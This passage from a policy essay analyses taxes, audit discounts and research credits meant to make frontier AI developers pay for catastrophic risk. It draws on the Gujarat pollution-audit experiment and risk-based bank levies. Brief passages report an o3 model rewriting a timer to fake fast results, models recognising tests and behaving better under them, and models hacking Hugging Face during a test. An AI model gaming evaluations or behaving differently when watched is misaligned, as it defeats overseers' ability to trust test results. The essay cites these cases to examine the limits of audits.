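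The best policy is therefore gradual adoption, starting with the sectors that could do the least damage. The economists illustrate this with an initial disaster probability of 20%, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. They assume that a disaster, if one is coming, arrives after 20 years on average, and that half of the sectors affected can't switch back. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year. At 3.8% it takes almost 60 years, because in this model a more powerful technology also does more damage in a disaster.

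Companies adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. The tax that corrects this for each sector is:

tax = μ × λ × η × (δ − γ) × Q / (r − g)

Here μ is the current probability that the technology is disastrous, λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster would arrive, and η is the probability that the sector can't switch back. δ is the damage to society and γ is the company's own share, both as multiples of Q, the productivity of the new technology. r is the discount rate, which measures how much less people value future output, and g is the technology's growth rate. The tax is thus a Pigouvian tax on a continuing risk.

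The tax is about 36% of output with the figures above, a discount rate of 4%, growth of 2.6%, and damage to others equal to the sector's whole output. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability μ would fall to about 8% and the tax to about 15%. With growth of 3.8%, however, the initial tax would be 250% of output, which amounts to a ban. Because the formula is so sensitive to growth forecasts, it seems more useful for showing the direction of policy than for setting a rate.

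The result about uniform taxes is more robust. A single rate for all sectors can delay adoption, but it can't change the order in which sectors adopt, because companies that would bear the least damage themselves still adopt first. A social media platform might profit from AI-generated disinformation that harms democracy, while a sector that poses little danger to outsiders holds back because its own losses would be large. Acemoglu and Lensman show that in such cases, temporarily prohibiting use in the most dangerous sectors can improve on an unregulated market. In general, combining the prohibition with a uniform tax works better than either alone.

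A tax on developers has a similar limitation if it ignores how customers use a model, because it would be the same for a travel agency's chatbot as for a system that controls part of the electricity grid. The case for delay comes from a theoretical model in which society learns about the danger equally fast however few sectors use the technology. If people discover problems mainly through use, some early adoption in low-risk sectors would be valuable, because people would learn less if every sector waited.

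### American proposals in 2026

US politicians have begun to propose AI taxes, but mainly to share AI's profits or to pay for its effects on workers and electricity supplies. Faivre and Cen reviewed four such measures in July 2026:

- Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for a one-time tax on large AI companies, payable in shares, to start a public wealth fund.
- Senator Mark Kelly proposed a fund, financed by technology companies, for workers, infrastructure and environmental protection.
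- Senator Elizabeth Warren called for an AI tax that would take account of data centres' energy use.
- Virginia's legislature approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use.

As Faivre and Cen describe them, none of the four taxes bases its rate on how safe a developer's models are. Virginia's tax may encourage a company to save electricity, but the company would pay the same for a dangerous model as for a safe one that used the same amount.

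The Sanders plan resembles an earlier proposal in *Sharing the Algorithm*, where Bearer-Friend and Polcz argue that public shareholders could obtain information and influence a company's decisions from inside. That might improve safety if the public's representatives voted for safer decisions. The financial effect of public ownership would not improve safety by itself, because a government that owned a tenth of the example developer would bear a tenth of the cost of each programme, and the ranking of the programmes would stay the same.

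Taxes have a political advantage in the United States because Congress can pass tax bills by a simple majority under a procedure called budget reconciliation, while most other laws need a larger majority in the Senate. But Faivre and Cen warn that wealthy AI companies could lobby for exemptions or a narrow tax base, and a complicated risk score would give them many details to dispute.

### Disasters that come before the tax

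A Pigouvian tax applies to the risk of harm, so the example developer owes its $54m even if the model never hurts anyone. The government could require payment before release and charge more if the developer later removed safeguards. One objection is that a tax authority works too slowly to prevent a catastrophe, and that collecting money afterwards is pointless. This is a good argument against taxing harm that has already happened, but not against taxing risk in advance.

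A tax on sales or releases would not cover dangers that arise before a model is released. The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, did so during a test. A safety tax would therefore also have to cover training and internal use, when outsiders know least about a model.

The revenue would not be enough to repair the damage either. At $54m per model, the government would need to tax about 333 models to cover one $18bn accident. Such an accident would happen about once every 333 releases on average, but it could happen with the first, before the government had collected enough.

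Bornstein and Bedi mention an alternative in which a developer pays a deposit and gets it back with interest if its model causes no safety problems within a set period. The example developer would prefer the extended programme only if the deposit exceeded about $14.7bn. With a $1bn deposit, doing nothing would still be cheapest, because a 1% chance of losing the deposit has an expected cost of only $10m. A tax can create the same incentive with a much smaller payment, but only if someone can estimate the probability of safety problems in advance.

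### Activity that moves abroad

Companies can also avoid a tax by moving. Bornstein and Bedi discuss a proposal to charge data centres 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour to reduce pollution, and object that it would encourage companies to relocate. Faivre and Cen expect taxes on local computing and corporate income to have the same effect, because companies can shift data centres, training and reported profits to places with lower rates. Relocation would be particularly unhelpful for safety, because a model trained abroad can still harm people in the country that imposed the tax.

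Taxes on sales are harder to escape. Under the proposal by Irwin and colleagues, a developer that bills a customer in Greece would owe tax there wherever its data centre was. A safety tax could work the same way, with a rate that depended on the model's risk score. A developer could then avoid the tax only by leaving the market, which it would do if the tax exceeded its profit there. Customers could still avoid the tax by downloading a model and running it themselves. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips to find these users, but this would require much more monitoring than an ordinary sales tax.

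Other governments may also retaliate. When European countries introduced taxes on digital services, many of which American companies provide, the United States threatened tariffs. Irwin and colleagues think countries acting together could resist such pressure better than one alone.

Cooperation between countries matters even if no company moves. Suppose a quarter of the $18bn in harm to outsiders would fall on one country, and its government taxes only the risk to its own residents. The example developer would pay $45m in tax without a safety programme and $13.5m with the extended one. Having no programme would cost it $65m in total, slightly less than the basic programme at $69m and much less than the extended one at $99.5m. The country would collect some revenue, but it would get no additional safety unless other countries taxed their share of the risk too.

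## Tax discounts for systems that pass a third-party audit

To tax developers according to risk, a government needs evidence about each model, which under an audit discount comes from an independent auditor. Every developer starts with the tax for a model without safeguards, and the government lowers it if the auditor confirms that the developer has reduced the danger. With accurate audits and well-chosen rates, this produces a Pigouvian tax. But a good audit result could save the example developer $126m, which gives it a strong reason to obtain one whether or not it has made the model safer.

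### From the base tax to repayment

A complete audit discount would have seven steps:

1. The government sets a base tax for a model with no verified safety programme. For the example developer this is $180m.
2. A public body publishes a standard that states what each grade requires, such as tests for dangerous abilities, protection against theft of the model and monitoring after release.
3. An accredited auditor examines the model and the developer's records.
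4. The auditor awards a grade.
5. The tax authority applies the rate for that grade, which is $108m for the basic programme and $54m for the extended one.
6. Inspectors later recheck some of the results, and the developer needs a new audit if it changes the model or removes a safeguard.
7. If a grade proves false, the developer repays the tax it saved, and pays a penalty as well if it misled the auditor.

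A country without an AI tax could offer the discount only on some other tax, such as corporation tax. A developer that made no profit would then gain nothing from passing the audit.

### Proposals so far

No country appears to have enacted such a discount. In September 2025 the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked whether the United States or the United Kingdom would do so before 2029 (*Before 1 January 2029, will either the U.S. or UK enact a...*, 2025). To count, a national law would have to make a tax incentive conditional on an independent security audit of a company's AI models. At the time, no such legislation had got past the proposal stage in either country. The question covers only security, which is narrower than safety, because a model could be perfectly protected against hackers and still help the developer's customers build weapons.

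The nearest academic proposal is *Racing to Safety*, by Eyal-Cohen and Arbel. It would give developers a tax credit for safety research, reward consumers who buy secure AI products, and take back tax benefits from unsafe developers to pay for public safety projects. The last part resembles the seventh step above. But a research credit rewards a company for its spending, while an audit discount depends on outside verification.

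Some proposals reward verified safety without lowering taxes. AI Frontiers' *Catalytic Regulation* suggests that governments favour systems verified as safe when they buy AI, and Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) describes a campaign by the non-profit Fathom to give certified developers some legal immunity. New AI tax bills in the US Congress base the tax on measures other than verified safety. According to Thomson Reuters' *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, one would charge large data centres 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, and another would tax tokens at a rate that depends on unemployment.

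### When cheating pays

Suppose the example developer runs the basic programme but claims to have run the extended one. The auditor wrongly accepts the claim with probability q. If the auditor sees through it, the developer simply pays the rate for the basic programme. Its expected cost, in millions of dollars, is:

42 + (1 − q) × 108 + q × 54 = 150 − 54q

The extended programme would cost the developer $140m in total, so the false claim is cheaper if q is more than 10/54, or about 18.5%.

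A developer with no programme could make the same claim. Its expected cost would be:

20 + (1 − q) × 180 + q × 54 = 200 − 126q

This is less than $140m only if q is more than 60/126, or about 47.6%. Both results follow from one rule:

cheating pays if q > 1 − (safety costs avoided ÷ tax saved by a false grade)

Developers are more tempted by the near miss, which means running the basic programme but claiming the tax discount for the extended one. Upgrading to the extended programme costs $44m and saves $54m in tax, so the developer gains only $10m by upgrading, and even a modest chance of fooling the auditor makes cheating more profitable. The near miss is also easier to get away with, because the developer can show the auditor a real safety programme that falls somewhat short.

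Auditors can also make the opposite mistake and fail a developer that deserves to pass. If an auditor wrongly downgrades an extended programme to basic with probability p, the honest developer's expected cost rises to 140 + 54p. The extended programme then remains the better choice only if p and q total less than 18.5%. A stricter auditor who reduced q by ten percentage points would not strengthen the incentive to choose the extended programme if p rose by the same amount.

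Rechecks and penalties make cheating less attractive. The table shows how high the chance of fooling an auditor must be before a false claim to the extended grade is profitable, assuming that rechecks are always accurate.

| Rule | Basic programme | No programme |
|---|---|---|
| One audit, no recheck or penalty | 18.5% | 47.6% |
| Recheck of one certificate in five, with repayment of the tax saved | 23.1% | 59.5% |
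| The same, plus a penalty equal to the tax saved | 30.9% | 79.4% |
| Two independent auditors who must both agree | 43.0% | 69.0% |
| One audit, but a failed claim forfeits the whole discount | 65.1% | 47.6% |

Repayment alone is a weak deterrent, because a developer that escapes the recheck four times out of five keeps most of its expected gain. With the same rechecks, a penalty of about $166m, or three times the tax saved, would make the near miss unprofitable even if the auditor could always be fooled. For a developer with no programme, the penalty would have to be $204m, but that is only 1.6 times the tax saved. If the penalty is set as a multiple of the unpaid tax, the multiple therefore has to be large enough to deter the near miss.

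Forfeiture strongly deters a developer that falls just short of a standard from claiming to meet it, because the developer risks paying $180m instead of $108m. But forfeiture also punishes honest developers for auditors' mistakes. If a developer expected the auditor to wrongly fail its extended programme more than about 8% of the time, it would be better off running and claiming only the basic one. Governments could reduce this problem by allowing appeals or by reserving forfeiture for developers that concealed evidence.

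Under a single pass mark, a basic programme would earn no discount, so the developer would not be tempted to exaggerate it into a better grade. The developer would then need at least a 47.6% chance of fooling the auditor before cheating saved it money. But grades are useful when the best programme is expensive. Suppose the extended programme cost $150m instead of $80m. With $54m in tax and $6m in expected losses of its own, the developer's total would be $210m. Under a single pass mark it would therefore do nothing, at a total of $200m, whereas with grades it would choose the basic programme, at $150m.

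The government could also make honesty more valuable by charging no tax on the extended grade. Cheating with a basic programme would then be profitable only above 59%. But the developer would no longer pay for the remaining $54m of expected harm, and might release a model that did more harm than good.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The chance of a false pass depends partly on who chooses and pays the auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested this in a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, Gujarat had required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor.

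Under the system's safeguards, auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees. The low price suggested that auditors often skipped some measurements and made up the results.

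The experiment covered 473 factories in and around the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly selected about half of them for a new system:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, and the factory had to accept the choice.
- Auditors received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the cost of the work.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat 20% of the readings, typically within two weeks.
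- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers also repeated readings at factories under the old system, without telling the auditors in advance, so they could compare the honesty of the two groups.

| Measure | Old system | New system |
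|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | 5% |
| Airborne particle readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Airborne particle readings just below the limit, according to rechecks | 19% | 14% |

"Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the legal limit. Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the rechecks found that 59% did. Auditors seem to have reported readings that would pass without attracting attention.

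False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing dishonest auditors. The factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, an account by J-PAL, the economists' research network. The dirtiest factories made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

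Under Gujarat's old system, about 44% of readings really exceeded the limit. By a rough calculation, audits concealed about two-thirds of those, compared with about one in seven (14%) under the new system. If AI auditors were as easy to fool as Gujarat's old ones, the example developer would profit from a false claim even with no safety programme. At 14%, honesty would be more profitable, but only narrowly, because a false claim in the near-miss case becomes profitable at 18.5%. AI audits could be much easier or harder to fool than those under either system.

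Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. For example, higher fees alone would not stop a factory from secretly paying its auditor, and rechecks have less effect if auditors still need a reputation for leniency to find clients. Some evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus helped separately, but the researchers did not assign it at random.

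In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors to factories across the state. According to J-PAL, software makes the matches, so neither auditors nor officials can influence them, and factories pay a fixed fee.

Frontier AI differs from Gujarat's factories in two ways. A second team can measure the same chimney with the same instruments and get a reasonably definite answer, but no instrument can measure the probability of a catastrophe. Randomly assigning auditors also works best with many auditors and clients. Gujarat had more than 30 audit firms in each year of the experiment, while frontier AI has only a handful of developers.

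### Bank levies that depend on examiners' ratings

The United States already has a compulsory levy that varies with an examiner's judgement. Banks pay premiums to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which repays depositors when a bank fails, and since 1993 riskier banks have paid more. Government examiners rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) on its capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. For most banks with less than $10bn in assets, the FDIC combines these ratings with financial ratios to set the premium.

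Under the rates that took effect in 2023, a smaller bank with an overall rating of 1 or 2 pays an initial rate of 5 to 18 cents a year per $100 of its assessment base, which is roughly its assets minus its equity. A bank rated 4 or 5 pays 18 to 32 cents. On a base of $5bn, the annual premium ranges from $2.5m for the safest banks to $16m for the riskiest, before adjustments. A bank that improves its rating saves money every year, much as a developer would under an audit discount.

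This levy avoids the conflict of interest in Gujarat's old system because banks cannot choose a lenient examiner. The FDIC also has a long record of US bank failures, including hundreds after the 2008 financial crisis, so it can check which ratings and ratios predicted failure. An AI tax authority would have no comparable record of catastrophes and would have to set its rates largely by judgement.

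Bank premiums also show how a risk-based levy can end up charging most companies the same rate. From 1996 to 2006 more than nine in ten banks paid nothing, because the law prevented the FDIC from charging well-capitalised, highly rated banks while its fund was large enough. The premiums therefore gave banks in the top group no financial reason to become safer. An audit discount could have the same weakness if nearly every developer reached the top grade and the government did not raise the standard.

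Even experienced examiners miss dangers. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve concluded in a review that its supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses as it grew. Those supervisors had legal powers, access to the bank's accounts and decades of experience with similar institutions, and AI auditors would start with less of each.

### What an AI audit can measure

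An auditor can test what a model can do, but the result may depend heavily on the scoring. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. METR did not consider the figures robust. If a tax rose with capability, one scoring decision could greatly change a model's tax rate.

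ARI's *Reward Hacking* (2025) gives an example of such cheating. METR asked OpenAI's o3 model to make a program run faster, but the model instead rewrote the timer so that the program always appeared fast. METR noticed, but an automatic test that recorded only the final time would have given the model an excellent score. Auditors therefore need to check how a model reached its answers, which takes much longer than counting the correct ones.

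A model may also recognise a test and behave better than it would in real use. Car regulators met a similar problem in 2015, when US authorities revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Volkswagen did this on purpose, and investigators could look for the code and the engineers who wrote it. An AI model could learn to do the same in training without anyone intending it, so an honest developer could submit a dangerous model and receive a good grade. A penalty for misleading the auditor would not prevent this, because the developer would not know that the grade was wrong.

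Auditors can more reliably check what the developer has done, such as whether it ran the required tests, whether staff investigated the results and whether the monitoring system works. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan for federal regulation from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, distinguishes checking whether a developer follows its published safety framework ("compliance assurance") from the harder task of judging whether that framework meets the government's standards ("adequacy assurance"). Under the plan, private auditors may eventually do some of the compliance work, but only the government would judge adequacy.

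The work could be divided in the same way for a tax. An auditor could verify that the example developer had carried out every part of the extended programme, and the government would decide how much the programme reduced the risk. But the tax could then be wrong even if the audit was honest. Suppose the extended programme actually lowered the probability of harm to 0.5%, not 0.3%. The correct tax would be $90m, but the developer would pay only $54m, and the discount would encourage it to choose the extended programme. Society would then bear a total cost of $180m ($80m for the programme and $100m of expected harm, including the developer's own), compared with $150m under the basic programme.

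A fixed list of precautions also encourages developers to neglect any that are not on it. ARI would have the regulator update its standards regularly, drawing on examiners' findings and new research, without lowering the required level of safety. With a tax discount, however, frequent updates can discourage long projects, because a developer deciding whether to begin a two-year safety project needs some confidence that it will still earn the discount when it is finished.

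Audits, like the tax itself, would also have to cover models before their release. ARI treats a developer's internal use of a model as a form of deployment, so examinations would cover it. An audit discount could likewise give the lower rate only to developers that have safeguards in place during training and testing.

### Who would carry out the audits

Private bodies called independent verification organisations (IVOs) would examine developers, but according to ARI, "no healthy IVO market exists today". RAND Forecasting Initiative notes that a British government study found that AI assurance providers struggled to obtain information and skilled staff. In Europe, a voluntary code for general-purpose AI models calls for external evaluation but exempts developers that cannot find adequate experts. A tax discount could not easily copy that exception. Developers would have little reason to look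 for an auditor if they could get the discount without one, but making them pay the full rate would mean that the shortage of auditors could cost a developer up to $126m.

New laws may increase the supply of third-party evaluators by creating demand for them. Illinois's SB 315, approved in 2026, requires frontier developers to undergo third-party evaluation and also places duties on the evaluators, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by a Washington research institute. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers only to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. Earlier versions of both required the evaluation itself, but legislators removed that requirement. An audit discount might meet less resistance than a mandate, because a developer could decline the audit and pay the base tax.

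The 2025 version of California's bill AB 1405 provided for AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and for the public to report auditors' misconduct. California has since adopted laws that create a process for validating AI auditors, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Enrolment alone would not show that an auditor could judge a frontier model, so a tax authority would probably also need to test auditors' competence.

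The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, also includes outside audits. Each company agreed to maintain internal controls during training and deployment, have a team check them, use an independent external auditor, and have an independent board committee receive the auditor's reports. The controls are meant to cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and to stop models from gaining unintended access to other systems.

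The accord is a weak foundation for a tax discount. It is voluntary, and Crowell & Moring report that the companies will meet regularly to establish standards. With a discount, they would be writing the standards that determine their own tax. The external auditor also assesses only whether controls, monitoring and detection operate properly, so a developer could pass with controls that worked as designed but were too weak for the model. Still, if the six companies keep their promise, several auditors will gain scarce experience inside frontier developers.

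A draft federal bill known as GAAIA would have independent third parties validate developers' safety reports and technical experts employed by the government evaluate the audit results, according to the Cato Institute. The government experts could recheck the auditors' work, as engineering colleges did in Gujarat, if developers gave them the same access as the original auditors.

ARI proposes several further protections against lenient auditing. Developers would pay examination fees into a fund run by the regulator, which would pass the money to the auditors. The government would rotate auditors, restrict staff from moving between auditors and developers, and cap the share of an auditor's income that could come from one developer. Such a cap is hard to meet when there are few developers. If there were five and the cap were 20%, a company that audited only frontier models would have to earn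 the same amount from each of them, leaving no room for another such company. ARI would adjust the cap to the size of the market.

The plan introduces private auditors gradually. At first, government examiners would carry out all the examinations. Once the regulator certified that enough capable auditors existed for a type of risk, each developer would undergo one examination by the government and another by a private auditor of its choice. Later, private auditors could carry out both examinations, with one auditor chosen by the developer and the other assigned by the government, although the government would always carry out some examinations itself. A marked difference between the two results would prompt a review, and an auditor could lose its accreditation.

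For the example developer, a second auditor raises the threshold for a profitable near miss from 18.5% to 43%, but only if the two auditors make independent mistakes. If both relied on the same flawed test, a model that wrongly passed one audit would also pass the other, and the threshold would stay at 18.5%. A government that pays for two audits should therefore require different methods. For example, one team could test the model while the other inspects the developer's records and interviews its staff.

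## Tax credits for companies' safety research

A tax credit for safety research lets a company subtract a percentage of its spending on qualifying research from the tax it owes. It requires only the corporation tax that most countries already charge, whereas an audit discount in its full form requires an AI tax.

### Credits, deductions and discounts

A deduction lowers the profit on which a company pays tax, while a credit lowers the tax itself. The US federal corporate tax rate is 21%, so a $10m deduction saves a profitable company $2.1m and a $10m credit saves it the full $10m. Unlike an audit discount, a research credit rewards spending, so a developer can claim it even for a project that fails. That suits research, because nobody knows the results in advance, but the government also pays for the research whether or not it makes any model safer.

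American companies already receive tax benefits for research of all kinds. According to *Research and development tax rules for AI companies*, the federal research credit is worth up to 20% of qualifying spending above a base amount, or 14% under a simpler method. Since July 2025, companies have also been able to deduct the cost of domestic research immediately instead of over five years. These benefits also make work on more capable models cheaper, so they give developers little reason to shift money towards safety. A special credit for safety research would encourage that shift only if its rate were higher than the ordinary credit's or companies could claim both.

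### The 25% proposal of March 2025

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive* proposes a 25% tax credit for research on AI security and "responsible development", on top of existing research incentives. To qualify, a developer would have to spend more on such research than in the previous year, publish its findings (with redactions where security required them) and maintain a publicly available policy on how it manages risk. The US Treasury and Internal Revenue Service would run the scheme, which would expire after ten years.

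The group's main example of the problem is OpenAI, which in 2023 promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on the control of highly capable AI. The company disbanded the team less than a year later. Arbel's *Catalytic Regulation* article for AI Frontiers puts the share the team received at 1% to 2%.

The condition about the previous year's spending could mean that only the increase earns the credit, or that any increase entitles the company to a credit on all its safety research spending. If a company spent $100m last year and $101m this year, the credit would apply to $1m under the first reading and $101m under the second.

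| Safety research this year | Credit if only the increase counts | Credit if all spending counts |
|---|---|---|
| $100m | $0 | $0 |
| $101m | $0.25m | $25.25m |
| $140m | $10m | $35m |

In both versions, the company that spends $140m has added $40m of research. The government pays 25 cents for each added dollar in the first version and almost 88 cents in the second.

Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives*, an explainer from the same group, supports both readings. It describes the condition as a way to reward new rather than existing investment, which suggests that only the increase should count. But its worked example applies the 25% rate to all $40m that a hypothetical developer spends. The example also treats the resulting $10m as income exempt from tax, which would make it a deduction worth $2.1m at the federal rate. A law would have to specify whether the rate applies to all spending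 or only the increase, and whether the benefit is a credit or a deduction.

Using last year's spending as the base creates another difficulty, because extra research this year raises next year's base. If the credit covers only increases and a company's spending grows every year, an additional dollar earns 25 cents now but reduces next year's credit by 25 cents. The company gains only a year's interest on the 25 cents, or about 1 cent at an interest rate of 5%. The original American research credit of 1981 had a similar flaw because its base was average spending over the previous three years. Congress changed the formula in 1989. If the credit instead covers all spending in any year when spending rises, a company can profit from irregular budgets. It would receive $35m every second year by alternating between $100m and $140m, but nothing by spending a steady $120m. A base fixed in advance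 would avoid both problems.

Requiring companies to publish their results addresses the public-good problem, since rivals could use them. It also makes the credit less attractive. A company that could claim $10m would refuse it if publishing gave away an advantage worth more than that.

### Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's framework

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose combining a tax credit for safety research with rewards for buyers and a way to take benefits back. They estimate that AI companies invest tens to hundreds of times more in making systems powerful than in making them safe. A credit could make safety research profitable without making other research unprofitable. They consider this important while American politicians see AI as a race with China.

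The proposed research credit is modelled on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave companies a tax credit for testing treatments for rare diseases. Arbel argues in the AI Frontiers article that drug companies already had plenty of money, and that the credit changed where they spent the next dollar. Hundreds of treatments followed. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect. The 1983 credit was originally 50%, twice the rate in the 2025 proposal, and the same law gave companies seven years of exclusive sales for each approved drug. A developer that must publish a safety method has no comparable exclusivity, although Arbel separately suggests patents with compulsory licences at modest fees.

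The second part of the framework is a credit for customers who buy AI services with a safety certificate. Arbel gives the example of a 10% credit on each token. The credit would also affect foreign developers that sell to American customers, much as tax benefits for efficient appliances led foreign manufacturers to redesign their products.

A buyer credit can be a strong incentive because a developer's sales are usually much larger than its safety budget. Suppose the example developer sells $540m of tokens, earns the certificate only with the extended programme, and can raise its prices by the full value of the credit. A 10% credit brings it $54m, which is less than the extended programme's net cost of $66m. At just over 12%, the extended programme becomes its cheapest choice. The government would pay about $66m and would have to trust the certificate. If the credit made AI services cheaper,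 it would also encourage more use, which would increase any harm that grows with use.

The third part is recapture, which requires developers whose systems prove unsafe to return their tax benefits. Narotzki, a tax scholar who reviewed a 2025 draft of the framework, describes a broader set of penalties that included tax surcharges for preventable risks. In a later article, discussed by Harpaz (2026) in *SSRN Review Roundup*, Eyal-Cohen argues that tax incentives can turn the public into an involuntary insurer of the harm companies cause, and proposes recapture as one way to manage that risk.

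Recapture would hardly change the example developer's decision, though it seems fair. If the developer received a 25% credit for the extended programme, it would have to return $20m after an accident. With a 0.3% chance of an accident, the expected repayment would be $60,000. A developer that had spent nothing on safety would have no safety credit to return, so recapture would need to include other benefits, such as the ordinary research credit. Even if $1bn of benefits were subject to recapture, the extended programme would reduce the expected repayment by only $7m compared with no programme.

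### A credit for the example developer

Suppose the government offers the example developer only a research credit, and that the whole cost of each safety programme qualifies. The table shows the developer's total cost, including its own expected losses from an accident.

| Safety programme | No credit | 25% credit | 75% credit | 90% credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20m | $20m | $20m | $20m |
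| Basic | $42m | $34.5m | $19.5m | $15m |
| Extended | $86m | $66m | $26m | $14m |
| Maximal | $205m | $155m | $55m | $25m |

With a 25% tax credit, the developer still chooses no safety programme. The basic programme becomes worthwhile at a credit of about 73%, and the extended one at 88%. The basic programme costs $30m and reduces the developer's own expected losses by $8m, or about 27 cents per dollar spent, so the credit has to cover the other 73 cents. The extended programme costs another $50m and reduces those losses by only $6m more, or 12 cents per additional dollar, so the credit has to cover the other 88 cents.

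The table leaves out corporation tax. If the developer could deduct all its costs and losses at 21% and keep the credit tax-free, the thresholds would fall to about 58% and 70%. They would return to 73% and 88% if the government taxed the credit as income.

With a credit above about 99%, the developer would choose the wasteful maximal programme, because it would pay almost none of the bill and so have no reason to economise.

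A credit also has almost no effect on whether a developer releases a model. Suppose again that the model would earn $120m, and that this is its whole value to society. With a 90% credit, the developer runs the extended programme, releases the model and keeps $106m, which is $6m more than it would keep without the credit or the programme. But the model costs society $140m in safety work and expected harm, so society would be better off without it. A Pigouvian tax would have stopped the release. A credit also does not pay for precautions that involve doing less, such as a three-month delay, because lost sales are not research spending.

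For these reasons, a credit can't by itself replace a charge for harm to outsiders. It can still help where safety work nearly pays for itself. A credit changes a company's decision about a project only if:

1 − credit rate < private return per dollar of cost < 1

A 25% credit makes the difference for projects that would otherwise repay the company between 75 cents and $1 for each dollar spent. Work on a chatbot's reliability might well fall in this range, because customers notice the improvement. The basic programme would too if the example developer stood to lose $6bn in an accident instead of $2bn, since it would then return 80 cents per dollar. A modest credit is therefore more useful to a developer that already faces substantial liability.

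Tax credits could also help developers fund research together. In the earlier example, a $50m project would save each of five developers $20m. A single developer would need a credit of more than 60% to gain from funding it alone. With a 25% credit, two developers that split the bill would each pay $18.75m, less than the $20m each would save. Without the credit, they would need a third partner.

### How much research a credit buys

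Governments have used research tax credits for decades, so there is good evidence that companies respond to them. In a survey published in 2000, the economists Bronwyn Hall and John Van Reenen concluded that a dollar of tax credit produces roughly a dollar of additional research. This average covers ordinary commercial research, most of which companies expect to profit from. The response could be smaller for safety research that mainly protects people outside the company. If experienced safety researchers are scarce, part of the money may also raise salaries without adding much research.

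Companies can also respond by relabelling ordinary spending as research. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, measured this using Chinese manufacturers' tax returns. Under the InnoCom programme, companies paid a reduced corporation tax rate of 15% if their research spending exceeded a set share of their sales. Before 2008 the threshold was 5% and the normal rate for Chinese-owned companies was 33%. A reform then set thresholds of 6% for small companies, 4% for medium ones and 3% for large ones, and lowered the normal rate to 25%.

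A company with sales of 1bn yuan and a taxable profit of 100m yuan would save 10m yuan in tax by reporting 30m yuan of research spending, enough to reach the threshold. If it really spent only 25m yuan, it could make up the difference by doing more research or by reporting 5m yuan of management costs as research.

Many companies reported research just above the thresholds. Chen and colleagues estimate that in 2011 the programme raised research spending by 25% at large companies, 17% at medium ones and 10% at small ones. Chinese accounting rules count research as an administrative expense, and they found that other administrative expenses dropped sharply at the same thresholds. This suggests that companies relabelled some of those expenses as research. Using a model fitted to these patterns, they estimate that 24.2% of reported research was relabelled.

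The programme still produced real research, and the economists calculate that benefits to other companies could plausibly justify its cost. They also found that a threshold can work better than an ordinary credit when relabelling is common. Companies had to apply for the lower rate and undergo a special audit, so officials could concentrate on fewer claims. This advantage matters less for frontier AI, because there are only a handful of developers and a tax authority could examine all their claims under either system.

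Arbel acknowledges the risk of relabelling but considers it modest. He argues that companies already have strong reasons to invest in capabilities, so it would be irrational for them to build elaborate schemes to divert a small safety subsidy there, especially when exposure could damage their reputation. This seems too optimistic, because a company can continue the same work and describe it differently on its tax return, without diverting anything. Under the 25% proposal, relabelling $40m of existing work would gain it at least $10m at almost no cost, whereas doing another $40m of safety research would cost it $30m after the credit.

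### Work that serves both safety and capability

Relabelling is harder to detect when the subsidised activity lacks clear limits, as safety research often does. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, came partly from research on making AI follow human intentions, but it also helped turn language models into popular products. Studies that Arbel cites find that scores on many safety tests rise with a model's general abilities, so a developer could present ordinary progress as safety progress.

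The 2025 proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation uses a broad definition with eight areas:

- governance
- security
- safety, meaning robustness and fail-safe mechanisms
- bias and fairness
- alignment with human values
- transparency
- data privacy
- human-AI collaboration

Research on how people and AI work together could include much of the design of a commercial chatbot. A developer free to choose among the eight research areas would probably start with the one that earned it the most, which might have little to do with catastrophic risk.

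A narrower definition could cover only work that outsiders can recognise from its subject, such as testing for dangerous abilities or protecting models from theft. But this work tends to benefit the developer less, so it needs a higher credit. A 25% credit has the most influence over projects that almost pay for themselves, which are often the hardest to separate from ordinary product development.

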